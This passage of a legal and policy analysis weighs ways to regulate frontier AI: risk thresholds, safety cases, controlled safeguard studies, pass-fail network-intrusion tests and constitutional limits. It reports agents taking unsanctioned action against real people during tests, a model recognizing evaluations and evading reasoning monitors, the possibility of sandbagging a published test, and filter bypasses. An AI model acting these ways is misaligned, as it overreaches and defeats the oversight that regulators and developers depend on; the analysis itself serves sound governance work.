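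| Share who get past the safeguards | 2% | Nothing, because the safeguards were off |
| Share of those who break into a critical system | 10% | Some evidence, from a network with no active defenders |
| Share of break-ins that cause a catastrophe | 1% | Nothing |

Multiplying these figures gives 0.02 catastrophes a year, or one every 50 years. If all three percentages are three times too high, the result is one catastrophe in about 1,350 years. If all three are three times too low, it is one about every two years. Reactor engineers also multiply uncertain figures, but they have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail. AI has little accident history from which to estimate any of these steps.

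Near misses could supply some of the missing data. In July 2026, AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, giving them internet access and turning off some safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 of those runs, in which an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. That is 8 percent of runs, but on one task under permissive conditions, so nobody could convert it into a rate for ordinary users. The NRC has studied near misses at reactors since 1979, partly because real accidents are too rare to learn much from. An AI regulator that collected near-miss reports for several years could narrow some of the ranges above.

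#### Numerical thresholds

The Administrator could define adequate protection with a number, such as a chance of catastrophe below 1 in 10,000 a year. Every developer would then have to meet the same level of safety, and the public could see how much risk the government had accepted. Developers would also be unable to justify a larger risk with larger benefits, as they can under the FRONTIER Act's standard.

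The objection is that nobody can estimate the risk well enough to apply the number. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung accept much of this in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). Because capabilities are easier to measure than risk, they recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set limits on what a model can do, and base most decisions on those limits. The NRC uses its safety goals in a similar way.

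Working backward through the table turns a yearly risk limit into a target that a laboratory can at least try to test. If the other figures stayed the same, a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year would require the safeguards to stop all but 1 in 10,000 attackers. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 30,000 independent attempts without a failure, which is feasible for automated attacks but not for teams of human experts. The target's accuracy also depends on the other figures in the table.

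#### Safety cases

A developer could instead support the finding with a safety case. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen, sorts the possible arguments into four kinds. The developer can argue that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it from doing so, that it would behave well even though it could cause harm, or that a trustworthy AI adviser has judged it safe.

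AISI's results make it very hard to argue that GPT-6.2 Astra is unable to carry out a serious cyberattack. OpenAI would have to rely mostly on controls, such as refusals, monitoring and restricted access, and its safety case would have to give evidence for the 2 percent in the table or for whatever figure it used instead. The main advantage of a safety case over a list of required tests is that the company has to state the assumptions its conclusion depends on. Those assumptions could still be false, so the Administrator would need staff able to challenge them, which the reviewers of the Nimrod aircraft's safety case failed to do.

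#### What would hold up in court

If the Administrator refused permission, OpenAI would probably lose an appeal. OpenAI would carry the burden of proof, and the Administrator's factual findings would need only "substantial evidence", in the lenient sense, to support them. Twelve break-ins, OpenAI's own rating and the shortage of data on the safeguards would very likely meet that standard.

Under the same lenient review, an Administrator who approved the model could probably win too, by citing the safeguards and the limits of AISI's test. The clause alone therefore does little to determine whether GPT-6.2 Astra would be approved. As with reactors, that would depend on the rules that defined adequate protection and on who wrote them.

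### Controlled studies of safeguards

> Illustration B: The Administrator shall refuse permission to deploy a frontier model if there is a lack of substantial evidence that its safeguards will have the effect the developer claims. "Substantial evidence" means evidence from adequate and well-controlled studies, including studies that compare the same model with and without those safeguards.

AISI ran half of such a study. It measured what GPT-6.2 Astra could do without cyber safeguards, which corresponds to the placebo group in a drug trial, but did not repeat the test with the safeguards on.

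The closest thing to a complete study concerns biology. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, compared several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. One of its tests measured whether the model would help someone evade the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives these results:

| Version of the model | Share of requests refused |
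|---|---|
| No biological safeguards | 0% |
| Trained to refuse, but with outside filters off (first version) | 2.1% |
| Trained to refuse, but with outside filters off (updated version) | 100% |
| All the safeguards planned for public use | 100% |

Comparing the versions revealed a fault that testing only the public version would have missed. The outside filters were blocking every request, but the refusals trained into the model had almost stopped working, so anyone who got past the filters would rarely have been refused. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on October 30, and OpenAI supplied the corrected version a week later. The version without safeguards scored about 70 percent on the task, so the model was refusing a task it could often do.

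The study still provides little evidence about what a determined attacker could do. A model may refuse every request in a benchmark and then comply when someone rewords a request or breaks it into innocent-looking pieces. SecureBio itself notes that attackers might bypass the filters.

A stronger study would randomly assign skilled people to the public model or a version without safeguards, give them a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, and count how many finished. If 60 percent succeeded without the safeguards and 10 percent with them, about 20 people in each group would very probably be enough to detect the difference. Showing that the safeguards almost never fail would take a much larger study. To show that fewer than 1 attacker in 1,000 gets through, the researchers would need about 3,000 people to try the public model and all of them to fail.

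Illustration B also shares a weakness with the drug statute, which sets no minimum size for a drug's effect. A developer could satisfy the clause by claiming that its safeguards stop half of all attackers and proving it with an excellent study. The Administrator would have to add a requirement that the effect be large enough to matter, as the FDA did for drugs.

#### Models that recognize a test

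In 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run cleanly only during the test. A language model could behave differently in a test without anyone having programmed it to. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows AI closely, writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's system card reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing evaluations than its predecessor and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time.

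AISI's 12 break-ins are good evidence of the model's ability whether or not it knew it was in a simulation, because a model can't fake an ability. Refusals are weaker evidence, because a model might refuse when it suspects a test and comply with a real user. Researchers can make tests look more like ordinary use, and a regulator could require the developer to compare the results with a sample of real conversations after release. After the Volkswagen scandal, emissions regulators similarly measured more cars on the road.

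#### Where drug-style approval fits badly

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024), the best-known analysis of drug-style regulation for AI, defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes companies test their products and can use the results to veto a release. These two powers reinforce each other. Companies follow the FDA's testing rules because they need its permission to sell a drug, and they also behave well because they will want permission for their next one.

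Carpenter and Ezell think the drug system depends on conditions that frontier AI mostly lacks. A molecule stays the same after approval, but people can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, and either change can make it more dangerous. Doctors know that liver damage is a common harm from drugs and can measure how often it happens, but some AI harms have no known probability and others may not have occurred to anyone. The FDA knows which companies are running trials, but AI developers can test in private, and foreign ones may ignore American rules.

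A failed drug can sit on a shelf without hurting anyone, but a thief could steal an unreleased AI model and use it. A regulator may therefore need to approve the training of some models as well as their release. Large training runs need big data centers, which could make secret runs easier to detect.

GPT-6.2 Astra shows the problem with a product that changes after it is tested. AISI tested a pre-release version from November 10 to 13, and OpenAI launched the model on November 17 with stricter safeguards. Illustration B would work better if the Administrator approved the model, its safeguards and its tools together, and required a new study when the developer loosened a safeguard or added a powerful tool. Changes that only tightened safeguards should not need approval, or the developer might have to wait for permission to fix a fault like the one SecureBio found.

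The objection about private testing has weakened somewhat since 2024, because governments and outside laboratories now test some models before release. But in the US, such testing still depends heavily on developers' cooperation. The objection about unknown probabilities has not weakened.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of requiring approval for AI models. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop. The 1906 drug law let the government remove products only after they were on sale. Review before sale began in the 1930s, and proof of effectiveness became mandatory in 1962. Each step relied on better science. They suggest that an AI regulator could likewise learn from reporting rules, incident data and improving tests before it gained the power to refuse approval. They also expect less of a race to the bottom than many people do, because European drug regulators eventually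 moved toward the stricter American approach.

With gradual learning, the worst harm might come before anyone has learned enough to prevent it. That matters more when a model's abilities grow quickly. A promise to finish the research later is also a poor substitute for evidence at the start. A study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008 found that, five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies.

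Illustration B would probably be the easiest of the three clauses for a regulator to use in court. The Administrator could refuse GPT-6.2 Astra because nobody had submitted a controlled study of its cyber safeguards, without having to prove that the model was dangerous. The FDA rejected hundreds of old drugs on similar grounds. If OpenAI submitted a study, the dispute would be over whether the testers had attacked the safeguards hard enough, and the court would largely defer to the Administrator on that question.

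### Pass-or-fail tests

> Illustration C: A developer may not offer a frontier model to the public if the model fails the network-intrusion test. A model fails if, with its cyber safeguards switched off, it takes control of the test network in more than 1 of 12 runs. The Administrator shall specify the test in objective terms, including the network, the model's starting access and tools, and limits on time and cost.

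GPT-6.2 Astra would fail by a wide margin. It broke into this network in all 12 runs, which puts its success rate there at 78 percent or higher, with 95 percent confidence. Nobody would have to weigh benefits or estimate the number of attackers to reach this conclusion.

Even so, the Administrator would probably lose a case that relied on the December runs. The setup error gave the models more access than the test's designers intended, so OpenAI could argue that the government had not run the published test. AISI plans to test an outside attacker and an attacker with a foothold separately, because the December results can't distinguish the two. In *Chrysler* and *Paccar*, the courts refused to accept informal assurances about flaws in a test. However, a laboratory could correct the error and repeat all 12 runs for about $2,000 of computing, whereas NHTSA has to destroy a car for each crash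 test.

#### Passing proves less than failing

Another model that never broke in during 12 runs could still have a true success rate as high as 22 percent, at the same level of confidence. Under Illustration C, a model that succeeds 10 percent of the time would pass about two times out of three. An attacker who ran that model 20 times would have an 88 percent chance of breaking in at least once.

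More runs would help. If a model failed 300 runs in a row, the regulator could conclude that its success rate on that network was below about 1 percent. At $168 each, the runs would cost about $50,000, which is little for a frontier developer.

No number of runs can show what the model would do with more help. AISI cautioned that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing power or different instructions. A legal test has to limit all of these so that companies know what they must pass, but attackers aren't bound by those limits. The result also depends heavily on which test the Administrator picks. GPT-6 Astra broke into Zero Energy in every completed run, but when the security company Irregular tested it on another set of challenges, it solved 39 percent of those rated "Hard" and none rated "Elite" (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*).

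#### Tests that go out of date

In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish an earlier network test called The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a test it expected to remain difficult for some time. Both Astra models completed it the first time AISI used it.

A vehicle standard can stay useful for decades because crashes don't change much. A federal agency usually needs a year or more to complete a rule, so an AI test could be obsolete before it took effect. Once every new model failed the test, Illustration C would amount to a ban on frontier models. Congress could avoid this by letting the Administrator quickly replace the test network with one that met criteria in the rule.

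Carmakers can see exactly how NHTSA will crash a car, but if the Administrator published the exact test network, a developer could train a model to do badly on it while leaving its wider hacking abilities intact. The Administrator could publish the specifications and keep the networks secret, but two networks built to the same specifications might differ in difficulty, much as the 1972 crash dummies could have stiff or flexible necks. Running several older models on each network first, and publishing their scores, would show whether the networks were similarly difficult.

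#### Ability and harm

Illustration C would ban GPT-6.2 Astra even if its public safeguards stopped every attack. It would also keep the model from ordinary companies that wanted to find flaws in their own networks. Testing the model with its safeguards on would be fairer, but a pass would then depend on how skillfully the testers tried to defeat them. The ban looks more reasonable for open-weight models, because anyone can download them and remove the safeguards. AISI found in its 2025 evaluations that these models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones, and it reported in 2026 that the gap had narrowed.

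Testing can itself cause harm, and AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) says the institute could resume most of them about two months later, with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring. If the law had required a passing result from one government laboratory, the pause would have stopped every release. A statute would need to name a second laboratory or state what happens when no test is available. The American and British governments already cooperate on cyber evaluations. In July they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, with 95 percent confidence intervals for the results (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)).

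### A floor that may only rise

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal by Americans for Responsible Innovation, would require each large developer to publish a safety framework, as California does, but a federal regulator would set minimum standards for what the frameworks contain. The regulator would update these standards on a fixed cycle and could never lower them. The plan would cover developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

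ARI separates two kinds of inspection. The first checks whether a developer follows its framework, and accredited private verifiers might eventually help with this. The second checks whether the framework meets the federal minimum, which only the government could judge. The Illinois audit mainly covers the first kind.

The rising floor differs from the NRC's backfit rule because ARI describes no cost test for improvements. If one developer demonstrated a stronger safeguard, the regulator could require it of all developers in the next cycle.

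This is easier to justify for AI than for reactors. A reactor's owner may have to rebuild part of a plant it expected to run unchanged for decades, whereas AI developers release new models every few months and can design a safeguard into the next one. ARI also wants to stop companies from weakening their own safety promises.

The regulator could lock in a mistake, as the NRC might have done if it had ordered filtered vents before its staff found how much pumping in water could achieve. ARI would allow technical requirements to loosen as safety science improved, provided the public's margin of safety did not shrink. But that margin has no agreed unit. A regulator who wanted to replace a refusal requirement with better monitoring of users would have to show that the two gave equal protection, and an opponent could always dispute the comparison. Officials who knew they could never reverse a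 decision might also hesitate to raise the floor. The system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, so the floor could still disappear all at once.

ARI would add an emergency power to halt development or recall a model. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would require substantial evidence of "present or imminent severe harm." The government would struggle to meet this test with AISI's results alone, because they show what GPT-6.2 Astra can do without safeguards but not that anyone was about to use it for an attack. Logs of attackers defeating the public safeguards would be much stronger evidence.

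#### Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026. The legislation would require developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. The government could block risky training. A developer that built a much stronger model might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

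The waiting period is the most enforceable part, because an inspector can check a date more easily than a safety argument. The law would still need to define "much stronger". The delay would leave enough time for existing tests, since SecureBio finished its work on GPT-6.2 Astra in 18 days and AISI's runs took four days. It would not leave enough time to build another Zero Energy. A waiting period also achieves little unless someone has the power to act on what the testers find, so Amodei's proposal to let the government block training matters. That power would address Carpenter and Ezell's concern that a model can be dangerous before its release, but Congress would have to specify what level of danger is unacceptable.

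David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," according to Axios. The worry is reasonable, because rules that a leading company can easily afford to follow may keep out smaller rivals. It applies less to duties that fall only on the few developers able to train the strongest models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release.

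### How much Congress can leave to an agency

Illustration A lets an official define "adequate protection," so a developer might argue that Congress had handed over its power to make law. The Supreme Court has not struck down a federal statute on this ground since 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld a program that charges telephone companies to fund service for rural and low-income customers, although Congress had set no dollar limit. Justice Kagan, writing for a 6–3 majority, held that Congress must make clear the general policy an agency is to pursue and the boundaries of its power. The statute met that test because it let the agency raise only what was "sufficient" for defined purposes.

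Illustration A would probably pass as well, since it names the harms to prevent and forbids the Administrator from considering cost. It would be more likely to pass if Congress also defined mass casualties and severe damage with numbers, as the AI bills do. The Court expects more guidance from Congress when an agency's power is broader, and control over the most advanced AI models is a broad power.

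The same decision bears on private verifiers. The program's opponents objected to a private company calculating how much money the program needed. The Court accepted the arrangement because the company worked under the Federal Communications Commission, which made the final decisions. ARI's plan easily fits that reasoning. A law that let a private verifier ban a model on its own authority would be much harder to defend.

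Under *Loper Bright*, a court might supply its own reading of "adequate protection" if Illustration A did not specify who defines it. But the Court accepted that Congress can expressly authorize an agency to define a term. One of its examples was a reactor law that requires companies to report certain hazards "as defined by regulations" of the NRC. The second sentence of Illustration A follows that model. A court would still check that the Administrator's definition stayed within the statute and was well reasoned.

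Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it claims a power of great economic and political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that a little-used part of the Clean Air Act did not let the Environmental Protection Agency push electricity production away from coal. All three illustrations plainly allow the government to keep a model off the market, but none mentions training, so an Administrator who used them to stop a training run would probably lose in court. Congress would have to write the power to stop training into the law.

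A vague standard is most vulnerable to legal challenge when the government punishes someone for violating it, because constitutional due process requires fair notice of what the law forbids. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside findings against broadcasters because the agency had not warned them that brief nudity or a single expletive could count as indecent. New York's original ban on "unreasonable risk" might have faced this objection. Premarket approval reduces the problem because the company learns whether it meets the standard before it acts.

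### First Amendment claims

Developers could also argue that a model is a form of speech, because it consists of computer code and produces text. The Supreme Court does not appear to have decided whether the First Amendment protects a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or its output. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

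If courts did treat models as speech, Illustrations A and B would be very hard to defend, because they require a license before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state law requiring cinemas to get approval for each film, the Supreme Court held that the censor must carry the burden of proof and must quickly either approve the film or go to court. Illustrations A and B put the burden on the developer and set no deadline. ARI's emergency procedure, in which the government must go to court within 72 hours, comes closer to meeting the *Freedman* requirements.

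The government's best answer is that the law regulates what a model does. In 2001, the federal appeals court in New York accepted that computer code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at the program's function. Breaking into a network is also a function, so the argument is fairly strong for Illustration C. It is weaker for biological risks, because the danger may come from a user reading and understanding an explanation.

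Rules that only require disclosure can also raise First Amendment claims. In 2024, a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court saw this as forcing companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. A developer could object similarly to a law requiring it to explain publicly which catastrophic risks it considered acceptable. Its objection to publishing a test result, such as 12 break-ins in 12 runs, would be weaker because the result is a fact about its product.
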